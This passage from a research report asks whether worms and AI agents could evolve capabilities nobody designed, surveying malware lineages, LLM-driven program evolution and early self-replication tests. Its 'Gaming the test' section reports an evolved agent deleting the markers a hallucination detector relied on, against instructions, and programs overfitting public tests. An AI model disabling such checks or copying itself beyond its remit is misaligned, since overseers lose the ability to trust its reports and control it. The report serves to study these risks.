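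These fixes show that harmless-looking variation can become useful when circumstances change. A worm might benefit in the same way if a defender blocked its usual route and one variant happened to behave differently. But the fixes restored behavior that programmers had already designed, and the bugs were small defects such as a missing condition or an extra statement. None of the variants fixed a bug that called the wrong function. Fixing it would have required finding the right function elsewhere in the program and calling it with exactly the right inputs, without breaking anything else. Gaining a new capability will often be at least that hard.

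Finished machine code can also be improved this way. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution* reports repairing security flaws in a commercial program without access to its source code, and reducing the energy that a set of benchmark programs used. This is further evidence that real machine code can accept useful changes. However, both cases belong to the breeder setting, because people chose the goal, supplied the mutations and kept the variants that did best.

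Brittleness is therefore a weaker objection to evolving worms than Ray and Spafford's generation thought. The stronger objections are that networks produce hardly any copying errors and that nothing reliably selects for the intermediate steps towards a new function. Random mutation could conceivably make a small useful change to a worm, but none of these experiments produced a substantial new function in ordinary software without people directing the process. To gain such a function on today's networks, a worm would almost certainly need changes from a source other than copying errors, such as programmers, other programs' code or language models.

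## Malware lineages in the wild

Malware has changed greatly since the 1980s. Copying errors are far too rare to explain this, and programmers made most of the changes that analysts can trace. Analysts have also recorded viruses changing by accident, sometimes by picking up code from another program.

Analysts almost never see one malware file produce another, so they collect files from infected machines and then work out which ones belong to the same variant lineage (versions descended from a common ancestor).

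### How analysts build family trees

Two files that share a lot of unusual code probably have a common ancestor, because programmers working separately rarely write the same thing. To build a tree, analysts first give each pair of files a distance, which is small if the files are similar. Suppose A and B are 4 units apart, A and C are 7, and B and C are 9. Analysts can then use neighbor-joining, a method from biology, to look for branches whose lengths add up to these distances. With three files, the only solution is branches of 1 unit to A, 3 to B and 6 to C, all meeting at a single point. If C is the oldest file, that point represents the common ancestor of A and B. A has changed less since then, so it probably appeared before B.

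In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built a tree of this kind from 103,883 malware files in 538 families. Malware authors usually compress or encrypt ("pack") their programs so that the real code appears only when the program runs. The researchers therefore ran each file in a virtual machine and examined the code in memory. They summarised the code's structure, its behaviour and an image made from its bytes as a list of 1,000 numbers, and used the distance between two lists as the distance between the files.

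Nobody knows the malware's true family tree, so the inferred tree was checked against the dates when people first submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. If two files have the same immediate ancestor, the one on the shorter branch should have the earlier date. The tree and the dates agreed for 87.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random ordering.

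That figure may overstate the tree's accuracy. A simpler method, which assumes that all lineages change at the same speed, scored 86.0%. This is odd because it places siblings at equal distances from their ancestor, so it cannot order them. Some of the agreement may come from siblings first submitted in the same year.

Even a perfect tree would not show who or what made each change. The three units of change on B's branch could come from an afternoon of programming or from a series of copying errors. Amalan and colleagues found that some families changed more than ten times as fast as others, but programmers may simply have revised the faster ones more often. Their tree also cannot show when a program takes code from several sources, and it connects all the families, even those that are unrelated.

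### Many files, few versions

Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, measured how much of malware's apparent variety comes only from packing. A malware author can pack the same program thousands of times and get thousands of different-looking files. The researchers unpacked 7,793 files from ten families and treated files with the same set of functions as one version. When tested on 13 open-source programs with known histories, their method ordered the versions with 95% accuracy on average.

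| Family | Files | Versions | Versions found in only one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 4,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Sytro | 1,354 | 6 | 0 |
| Klez | 750 | 64 | 47 |
| Urelas | 206 | 123 | 105 |
| All ten families | 7,793 | 293 | 203 |

Allaple's 4,000 files differ from one another but contain only six programs. An accidental change is more likely to be among the 203 versions that appeared only once. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that the single files in Urelas reflect experiments by its authors or gaps in the collection. A corrupted copy or an unpacking error would look much the same in their graph.

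Some differences between malware versions are too large for copying errors to plausibly explain. In the Picsys family, one version has 16 functions and the next has the same 16 plus another 351. Either a programmer added the extra functions, or they were already in the earlier version and the unpacking missed them.

### Mirai after the leak

Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. In 2016 it attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit. Its source code also leaked that year, and the leak led to many variants. Since analysts know what the original code looked like, they can tell a good deal about how its relatives arose. Amalan and colleagues compared several of them:

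| Relative | What it shares with Mirai | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Okiru | Most of the same named functions (82% overlap) | Runs on another type of processor |
| MooBot | 14 of 37 characteristic functions, including the whole attack framework | Has additional attack methods |
| Bashlite | Functions for finding devices and stopping other programs | Has none of Mirai's attack code |

The function names are the best evidence of who changed the code. MooBot kept many of Mirai's names, and its new attack functions have descriptive names in the same style. Copying errors would not produce such names, so a programmer working from Mirai's code almost certainly wrote the new functions.

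MalTree lists Bashlite as Mirai's closest descendant, but according to the history that Amalan and colleagues cite, Mirai's developers borrowed Bashlite's scanning code. The tree found a real connection but apparently reversed its direction. A simple similarity score can also miss a connection altogether. MooBot's named functions overlap with Mirai's by only 4%, largely because its developers used different standard components.

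Source code makes borrowing easier to trace. Amalan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that looked for reused functions in the source code of 6,032 Windows malware programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. Using source code avoids the errors of reconstructing code from compiled files, but it excludes malware whose source nobody has published.

Humans directed the changes to Mirai that analysts can explain. Programmers chose what to copy, what to add and which devices to support, and these decisions produced a branching family with inherited differences.

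### Why self-altering malware stays the same underneath

Polymorphic viruses alter their own code without a programmer present. This produces endless variations of the inherited code, but it has not produced new functions, because the programmer wants every copy to work and designs the virus to make only changes that should leave its function intact.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares these changes in appearance to silent mutations, which alter DNA without altering the protein it encodes. Being able to keep changing helps the virus, but a copy with one appearance is usually no fitter than a copy with another. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation".

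In 1994, Spafford, who did not count polymorphism as evolution, asked whether computer viruses are a form of artificial life. He checked them against a list of nine properties of living things. Viruses clearly store a description of themselves, but he doubted that they fully reproduce themselves, because the computer does the copying. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which someone could use to build a machine that copies the blueprints. He also argued that viruses have no real metabolism, since most computers use the same energy whether they run a virus or a game.

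Spafford concluded that viruses were not alive and that nobody could make them alive without drastically changing the definition of life. But a program does not have to be alive to evolve. His objection about copying also applies to the programs in Tierra, which evolved even though they depended on a computer to run them. Only his claim about the source of variation bears directly on evolution.

That claim rests partly on cases that looked like evolution but were not. The DenZuk virus, for instance, searched for copies of another virus, Brain, and overwrote them. A programmer wrote this behaviour, though in a biological population it would suggest that a predator had evolved. Spafford's case is weaker for variants that differed by only two or three instructions. He wrote that the source "appears to be programmers", which is reasonable, but a change that small could also be an accident.

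### Changes that nobody intended

Several accidents come closer to undirected evolution than anything in the Mirai family:

| What changed | Inherited? | Did it help? | New function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonessential part of the CIH virus | Apparently | Yes, most scanners missed the variant | No |
| Corrupted lines in Word macro viruses | Yes, if copying still worked | Sometimes, if scanners missed them | None recorded |
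| Macros lost from Word viruses | Yes, in variants that could still copy themselves | Unknown | No, functions disappeared |
| Macros picked up from other programs | Yes | Unknown | Borrowed functions only |
| Wazzu translated for Word 97 | Yes | Yes, it could spread in a newer program | Old function in a new setting |
| Worms infected by viruses | Yes, when the worm copied the infected file | Probably, for the virus | Borrowed functions only |

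Chen Ing Hau, a Taiwanese university student, wrote the CIH virus, according to Ducklin's *20 years ago today what we can learn from the CIH virus*. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that random corruption later created a variant that could still replicate but that most scanners no longer recognised. This meets the basic conditions for natural selection, since an accidental difference gave some copies a better chance of surviving, but the variant gained no new capabilities.

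Word macro viruses changed much more often. A macro is a small program inside a document, meant to automate routine tasks, and a macro virus may consist of several macros. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, an error in Microsoft Word corrupted macros at random and produced thousands of variants.

Corrupted code would break most ordinary programs, but macro viruses tolerated it well. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives three reasons. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a corrupted line did no harm until Word reached it. Many virus writers set Word to skip any line that caused an error. Lazy virus writers also pasted the same copying code into several macros, so a virus could lose one macro and still spread. Macro viruses therefore had unusually high mutational robustness, although nobody had designed them to evolve.

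Macro viruses often evolved by losing macros. Because of a bug, the Rapi virus (Rapi.A) failed to copy some of its macros when a user saved a document in a particular way. The reduced version, Rapi.A1, soon lost more macros and became Rapi.A2, which was stable. Antivirus programs could cause similar losses. Bontchev describes a computer infected with two viruses, Concept and Dzt.A, whose macros had become mixed. A scanner that could detect only Concept would delete the macros with Concept's names. The one macro that remained was a working virus, which analysts called Dzt.B.

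The viruses lost parts because of bugs, and there is no sign that the smaller ones spread better. Losing parts can help a program that competes on copying speed, as it did in Tierra.

Macro viruses could also gain macros. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, explains that Word copied macros by name, so if two viruses on one computer had macros with the same name, one virus could end up copying the other's macro. Antivirus researchers called this mating. Some of the resulting mixtures could replicate, unlike most of Spafford's Macintosh hybrids. Many known viruses had also picked up part of ScanProt, a tool that Microsoft released to fight the Concept virus.

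Another virus, Cebu, copied every macro it found in a document, apparently because its author assumed there would be no others. It could therefore accumulate macros as it spread. One of Bontchev's customers ran ScanProt to remove Cebu and ended up with ScanProt's macros in documents throughout the system.

These mixtures are the best evidence in the malware record of functional change without a programmer. Bontchev writes that they usually behaved very differently from either parent. For example, a virus could inherit another virus's instructions to delete files on a certain date, but someone had written those instructions. A mixture would count as having an undesigned capability only if it did something neither source could do, and neither Bontchev nor Muttik documents such a case.

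The Wazzu virus is harder to classify. Word 97 used a new macro language and included a converter for older macros. Virus Bulletin (1999) reports that Microsoft programmed the converter to reject the most common viruses, but that test versions of the software lacked this safeguard and converted several. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, someone probably used one of these versions to open and save a document infected with Wazzu, and the converted virus then spread around the world.

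Unlike its ancestor, the descendant could spread as a native Word 97 virus, though nobody had intended this. By Taylor's classification, this comes close to an expansive novelty. But the translation was hardly a mutation, because Microsoft's programmers had built the converter to make old macros do the same job in the new language, and it did that for the virus. *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* calls viruses converted this way "natural upconverts".

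### Viruses that travelled inside worms

A virus that infects program files may also infect a worm, since a worm is a program file too. When the worm copies its file to another machine, the virus goes with it. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a virus called Pinfi that spread this way.

In January 2012 the antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 malware hybrids among 10 million files. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) describes one, in which a virus called Virtob infected a worm called Rimecud. Rimecud stole passwords and could spread through file-sharing programs and USB drives, among other routes. Virtob added its own way for an attacker to control the machine. The hybrid had both sets of functions, and probably nobody planned the combination.

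Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) extrapolated from the 0.4% rate to about 260,000 hybrids among the world's estimated 65 million malware samples. That estimate assumes Bitdefender's files were typical. It also counts files rather than lineages, so a worm that was infected by a virus on one machine and never spread further would still count as a hybrid.

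A virus that cannot cross a network on its own gains an advantage when a worm carries it, and the pair can pass that advantage on. But *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) points out that Bitdefender offered no evidence that the combination did more damage than the two programs would do separately on the same computer. Bitdefender also did not report any function that neither program already had. The hybrids show that code from different authors can easily end up travelling together, but not that it then evolves into anything new.

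### Could malware evolve by borrowing code?

In 2008 Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware could gain the variation it lacks by borrowing code from other software. Malware already replicates, and security software already removes some copies and misses others. They thought random changes to machine code would almost always break the malware, but that it could also take in whole working functions from the operating system or other programs. A borrowed function would be much less likely to break the malware, and very occasionally it would be useful.

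They also argued that this need not take long. Avida's programs evolved complex functions in days. In a laboratory experiment, *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. They estimated that malware could pass through a similar number within weeks. If malware could take in functions this way and its surroundings offered something to exploit, they argued, complex adaptations would be "an expected result rather than an improbability".

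Someone would have to program the malware to borrow code, but that would not mean they had designed every result. Ray wrote the software that mutated Tierra's programs, and the hyper-parasites still surprised him.

A more serious problem is that a harmless addition may not be useful. A borrowed function does nothing unless the program runs it at the right time, gives it suitable inputs and uses the result. This was less of an obstacle for macro viruses, because Word ran certain macros automatically when a user opened or closed a document, so a borrowed macro could work immediately. Macro viruses are the closest thing to a natural test of the argument, and analysts recorded viruses that had combined or lost macros, but no new functions.

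The estimate of a few weeks also looks optimistic. To complete 31,500 generations in three weeks, a lineage would have to reach a new machine roughly once a minute. If every copy made two more, the thirtieth generation would contain about a billion copies, so the worm would soon run out of machines. It could continue only if people kept cleaning machines that it could infect again, or if new variants kept replacing old ones. Bacteria in a laboratory don't have this problem because researchers keep giving them fresh food.

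Iliopoulos and colleagues showed that single accidents can help malware, but their examples came from different viruses, and they described no lineage in which one useful accident built on another. They acknowledged that complex functions require intermediate steps that evolution can reach, and Avida's designers had rewarded those steps. In the summary of their argument they promised "theoretical proof", but they offered a model and examples, with no experiment. They also conceded that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts to write it, and that most evolved malware might be harmless.

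### Surroundings that change faster than the malware

Smith explains the same history without any evolution inside the programs. In ecological succession, some species gradually replace others in the same place, as when plants recolonised Bikini Atoll after nuclear tests. Smith argues that malware follows a similar pattern, in which a new technology creates an opening, programmers write malware to exploit it, and defenders or further changes in technology close it.

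Smith traced this pattern through 8,530 malware families and major variants that appeared between 1986 and 2013, mostly using records from the security company Symantec. Viruses that spread on floppy disks dominated until about 1996 and declined as people stopped using the disks. Macro viruses then spread rapidly, but Microsoft made Word ask before running macros, and by 2006 macro viruses were no longer a major source of new malware. Large worm outbreaks became rarer from about 2008 as software companies fixed the flaws that worms had exploited.

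To measure diversity, Smith calculated

N₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of new malware belonging to type *i*. The result is 4 if viruses, macro viruses, worms and trojans are equally common, and 1 if only one type is left. Diversity peaked between 2000 and 2002 and then fell. By 2013, 87% of the malware that Symantec detected consisted of trojans, which rely on users to spread them and do not copy themselves. Viruses made up 9% and worms 4%. Applied to those detections, the formula gives about 1.6.

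The surroundings exerted strong selection, but much of it worked against self-replication. Within about ten years, they also eliminated macro viruses, the type most prone to accidental change. This fits the ecosystem setting in one respect, because nobody chose the overall outcome. But programmers supplied the variation, and trojans replaced worms rather than evolving from them.

Smith's further claim that "All new variants so far found have been human designed" is too strong, because analysts had catalogued Rapi.A1 and Dzt.B, which nobody designed. Smith's data could not have revealed such exceptions, since they record when each variant appeared and what type it was, but not who or what produced it. Smith does list functional mutation without human direction among malware's possible future dangers, so the succession view does not rule it out.

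### What decades of records can prove

None of these sources confirms a malware capability that no one designed. That is evidence against such capabilities only to the extent that analysts would have noticed one, and they could have missed one in several ways.

Antivirus companies often have good reasons to ignore differences between variants. The CAP virus, written by a 14-year-old in Venezuela, could pick up macros in so many combinations that Bontchev and his colleagues decided to treat them all as one virus. Bontchev acknowledged that, as a result, a scanner might report ordinary CAP even when a borrowed macro had made it destructive. A scanner could also misidentify an unknown variant as the remains of a known virus and delete it before researchers saw it. Later, Symantec increasingly used general rules that caught many variants without naming them, which Smith had to exclude from the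 count.

An analyst who noticed a new function would probably assume, usually correctly, that a programmer had added it. To show that the function arose without a programmer, the analyst would need the parent version, evidence that the parent lacked the function, and some reason to rule out a human editor. Family trees based on scattered files rarely provide all three.

Finding no undesigned capabilities in malware can be much weaker evidence that they are rare if analysts would miss most cases. Suppose analysts had examined 3,000 independent lineages of self-replicating malware and found none. If they would have recognised every case, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one lineage in 1,000 had such a capability. If they would have recognised only one case in 100, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in ten.

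If a new function helped a worm spread far more widely, analysts would be much more likely to notice it, because they study major outbreaks in detail and would have many copies to examine. The record is therefore good evidence that capabilities nobody designed have not driven any major, closely studied outbreak. It is much weaker evidence about functions that were rare, short-lived or of little use to the malware.

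The record of malware in the wild comes from a period when malware had very little inherited functional variation except what programmers gave it. The long absence of new functions may reflect that shortage more than the limits of selection. Malware that calls a language model while it runs could have a better supply of variation, so the older record is a poor guide to what it might become.

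## AI-written code as a source of variation

Random mutation changes code without regard to what the code does, so most of its changes break something or achieve nothing. A language model reads the parent program before writing a new version. Because it was trained on code that people wrote, its changes usually follow the rules of the programming language, and it can make several changes at once that work together.

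In one example from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), an AI agent had an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, and a language model gave it one that could replace a chosen passage. In a single generation, the model added a function to make the replacement, changed the tool's inputs to match, updated the check on file paths and wrote tests. None of these changes would have been much use alone. Random mutation would have had to produce them all together, or one at a time with no selection to preserve the early ones.

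*Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that before language models, most systems that evolved programs swapped larger blocks of code, such as whole if/else statements, because mutating code one character at a time leaves far too many possible changes to try. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make the changes instead. The model's training data included changes that programmers had made to real code, along with their descriptions of those changes, so it could imitate the edits a person might make.

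The 2022 system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that design walking robots for a simulated world called Sodarace. The model's original training data included plenty of Python but nothing from Sodarace. The model could therefore produce working designs in a new domain as long as it could write them in a language from its training data.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve problems set by its users. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version. The system then repeats a loop:

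1. It picks a parent program from a database, plus some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It gives these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes replacements for particular passages of the parent.
3. It applies the changes, runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

Each new program inherits most of its code from one parent but can also take ideas from several others.

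AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a 48-multiplication method that works in any number system that allows division by two.

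The 48-step method could not have come from a model's training data, because nobody had found it before. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found this one. Many of the improvements were standard techniques, such as adding random noise to help the search escape dead ends.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on 67 problems, with AlphaEvolve rediscovering the best known solution in most cases and improving on it in several. The model could have learned published solutions in training, so only the improvements clearly go beyond its prior knowledge. Georgiev and colleagues add that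 experts could probably have made some of the improvements with conventional methods.

Users set the test in every case, and this can be hard work. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly, and sometimes does poorly otherwise.

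AlphaEvolve has since moved into ordinary use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it helped a model for planning electricity grids find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and it now regularly helps design Google's AI chips. It became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). The method works outside Google's system too, since the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

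### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs that people will use, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, which then write the next generation of agents. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

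Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, including its tools and working methods. Offspring inherit the code, which can change, while the model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents and selects parents from it, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A selected agent examines its own test records, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its code to add it. The offspring joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, because otherwise it could not produce offspring.

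The researchers started with one simple agent and ran 80 generations, producing one agent in each. They measured progress on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
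| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive made a big difference. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as some of the Avida lineages that evolved EQU passed through harmful mutations. Much of the gain did not depend on self-improvement. When the unimproved starting agent made every change, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks.

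Boudry counts the system as breeding because people chose the benchmarks. The improvements let the best agents view and edit parts of files, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to pick the best attempt. Builders of coding agents already used similar techniques, and the best evolved agent scored about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people. The improvements show little sign of anything outside the model's prior knowledge.

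Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would keep improving in longer runs. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly on its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. Those changes are only adaptation by a single agent unless later agents inherit the new tools.

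### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) sets up an arms race in which programs must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals. Biologists name such races between species after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The race takes place in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. The warriors are written in Redcode, the brittle language that Ofria and colleagues tested in Avida.

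The researchers first evolved warriors against 294 opponents written by people. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors, and the system ran 1,000 rounds of changes for each opponent.

| Warriors | Opponents defeated |
|---|---|
| One warrior, written in one attempt | 1.7% on average |
| Eight warriors, counting a win by any of them | 22.1% |
| One evolved specialist per opponent, counting a win by any of them | 89.1% |

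Repeated changes and testing thus produced much better programs than the model could write in one attempt. Part of the improvement may come from trying many more programs, since the comparison is between eight attempts and hundreds of thousands. The specialists were also narrow. On average, each defeated or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors.

In the main experiment, each round's evolved champion joined the opponents for the next round. This made the test less fixed than a benchmark, although the researchers wrote the scoring rule, which rewards surviving and outlasting rivals. Some warriors copy themselves during a match, but those copies do not become the next generation. Outside software did that copying.

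Over 96 runs, later champions did better against human-written warriors they had never met. One evolved warrior defeated about 80% of them. But behaviour changed less with each round, and separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour even though their code stayed different. Some slowing was inevitable, because each new opponent makes less difference as the list of opponents grows. The convergence between separate runs is more surprising and suggests that the race was leading towards one good all-round strategy instead of an endless series of new ones.

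Redcode is rare in language models' training data, so the evolved warriors probably went beyond anything the model had memorised. Their strategies were less new. One warrior combined copying itself with scattering harmful instructions through memory, two techniques that human players already used.

### Does a language model remove the barrier of brittle code?

A language model makes brittleness much less of a problem, but these experiments don't show that brittleness disappears. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in a run and gave a model the prompt that produced each one ten more times. In the median case, all the new programs ran and passed the evaluator's basic checks. The new programs almost never matched the original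 exactly, but their median score was 76% of the original's.

These prompts had already produced a success, so their results are probably better than typical. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder test because its offspring have to keep the ability to edit code, and only 51.3% did. That is higher than the 36.8% of random changes that ordinary programs survived in tests by Schulte and colleagues, even though the model's changes were often much larger. But the two studies measured survival differently, so the comparison is rough.

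If about half of all offspring cannot reproduce, each agent needs about two offspring on average to keep the number of working agents steady. In the two versions of the system that lacked either the archive or self-improvement, only 32.5% of offspring could still edit code, so each agent would have needed about three.

Kumar and colleagues did not run a version of Digital Red Queen with random mutation, so their experiment cannot show how much the language model helped. Other researchers had already evolved strong warriors without one, though mostly for versions of the game with a small memory.

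### Does it supply open-endedness?

A language model can make larger changes than random mutation, but it may keep making the same ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had a model change a small program that controls a simulated agent, then change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They removed selection by accepting every valid program, regardless of quality.

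They counted both different programs and different structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right. For most instructions, the model soon started going round in circles:

| Source of changes | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | About 270 | About 143 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
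| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |

The figures are averages per chain of 300 steps. In a broader test of 50 differently worded instructions, 87% of chains produced fewer than 20 structures. Some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs.

Results also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced a new program at every step of its best chain. Each pairing of model and instruction had only one run, so these differences are less certain, but they show that a language model can avoid getting stuck in this way.

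The experiment used a tiny language and measured the form of programs, not their behaviour. Selection might also move a model away from the patterns it produces most often. But in systems that use selection, Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score, but they were much rarer. To test how much of the progress came from tuning alone, Pelleriti and colleagues ran 24 trials in which ordinary optimisation software adjusted the settings of programs taken from partway through mathematical runs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the run, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score.

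Most runs also levelled off early. The median run reached its best score about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical tasks, and about halfway through on programming-contest tasks. Each run lasted only 100 steps, so longer runs might have started improving again. But this pattern fits Taylor's account of populations whose test of success never changes.

Some systems let agents rewrite both their own code and the procedure that modifies it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls two of these, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended". The term means that every part of the system can change, but the system may still stop improving.

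### The fixed model as a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, because inherited changes affect only the code around the model. They ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and then put a newer model into the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The inherited code therefore helped a model it had not evolved with, and the better model raised the best score further. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent was only about one percentage point ahead of the starting agent after a model swap.

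A stronger model does not always help. In early tests, Kumar and colleagues found no significant benefit from larger models in Core War. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model could beat the published record on one fairly easy problem but needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Mixing in a cheaper model sometimes worked better than using only the best one, perhaps because the weaker model produced different ideas.

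Code evolved this way can go beyond what the model learned in training. Testing adds information that the model lacks, and a series of small successes can lead to a program that the model would never write in one attempt. But the model still influences which changes are likely, so a useful change that it almost never generates may never get tested.

People can also raise the limit on what self-replicating programs can do by releasing a better model. If a program sends requests to a model that the provider later upgrades, the program may gain abilities without any change to its inherited code. An observer could easily mistake this gain for evolution.

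### Gaming the test

Programs that evolve under a test may learn to pass it without doing what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its agents. The underlying model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool use and its results instead of using the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was made up.

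One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions had told it not to change them. The model could no longer copy the markers into its text, so the detector found none, but the fault remained. The detection code was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more common when they could see it.

Cheating can also be less obvious. Pelleriti and colleagues tested programs that four systems had evolved on the public tests of programming contests against the contests' private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. On one problem, the programs' public score rose while their private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

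A worm on an open network would have no benchmark to game, since it would succeed only by spreading. But defenders would still test it with detectors. Selection can favour variants that get past a detector, as it did with the agent that removed the markers and with Ofria's programs in Avida.

### Does a function proposed by a model count as undesigned?

A function that a language model wrote can still count as an undesigned capability, because the model is not a person. It does not count if the model reproduced it from training data, because a person wrote the original. The program has then copied existing code, much as macro viruses copied each other's macros. A function also does not count if people set a test that requires it.

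AlphaEvolve's 48-step multiplication method was new, but people had asked for a method with fewer multiplications. Nobody specifically asked the Darwin Gödel Machine for a better editing tool, but programmers had written similar tools before. Removing the markers is a stronger candidate because nobody wrote or wanted that change, and the instructions prohibited it. But it disabled an existing function instead of adding one, and the researchers' scoring unintentionally rewarded it.

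It will often be difficult to tell whether a model has copied a function, adapted it or invented it. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that a better score could come from new structure, from retuning, or from recombining ideas from the model's training. An analyst who found an unfamiliar function in a worm would face the same problem, and would usually not know what was in the model's training data.

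A program can also gain a function that no person designed but that did not evolve blindly. Models in these systems receive instructions to improve the program, and often its past scores, so their changes are much more directed than mutations. The process is therefore less Darwinian by Friederich and Boudry's standard. This makes little difference to a defender, however, because one copy of the program could still have functions that another lacks.

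A language model could therefore supply the inherited variation that worms on today's networks lack, but it would not supply the rest of what evolution needs. In all three systems, outside software maintains the population, runs the tests and selects which programs have offspring, and none of the programs has to find a computer to run on.

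## Replicating AI agents: laboratory tests and reported cases

Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and some agents can. Most of the studies measured only replication and covered only briefly, if at all, whether copies varied, passed on their differences or spread better because of them.

An AI agent has more parts to copy than an ordinary worm: the weights of its language model (the billions of numbers learned in training), the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, and a set of instructions. The weights of one model in these tests take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 30 million times the size of the largest viruses that Spafford described in 1994. A change to any of these parts could in principle pass to later copies, but changing weights usefully normally takes further training,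 and the replication tests used models as their developers had released them.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

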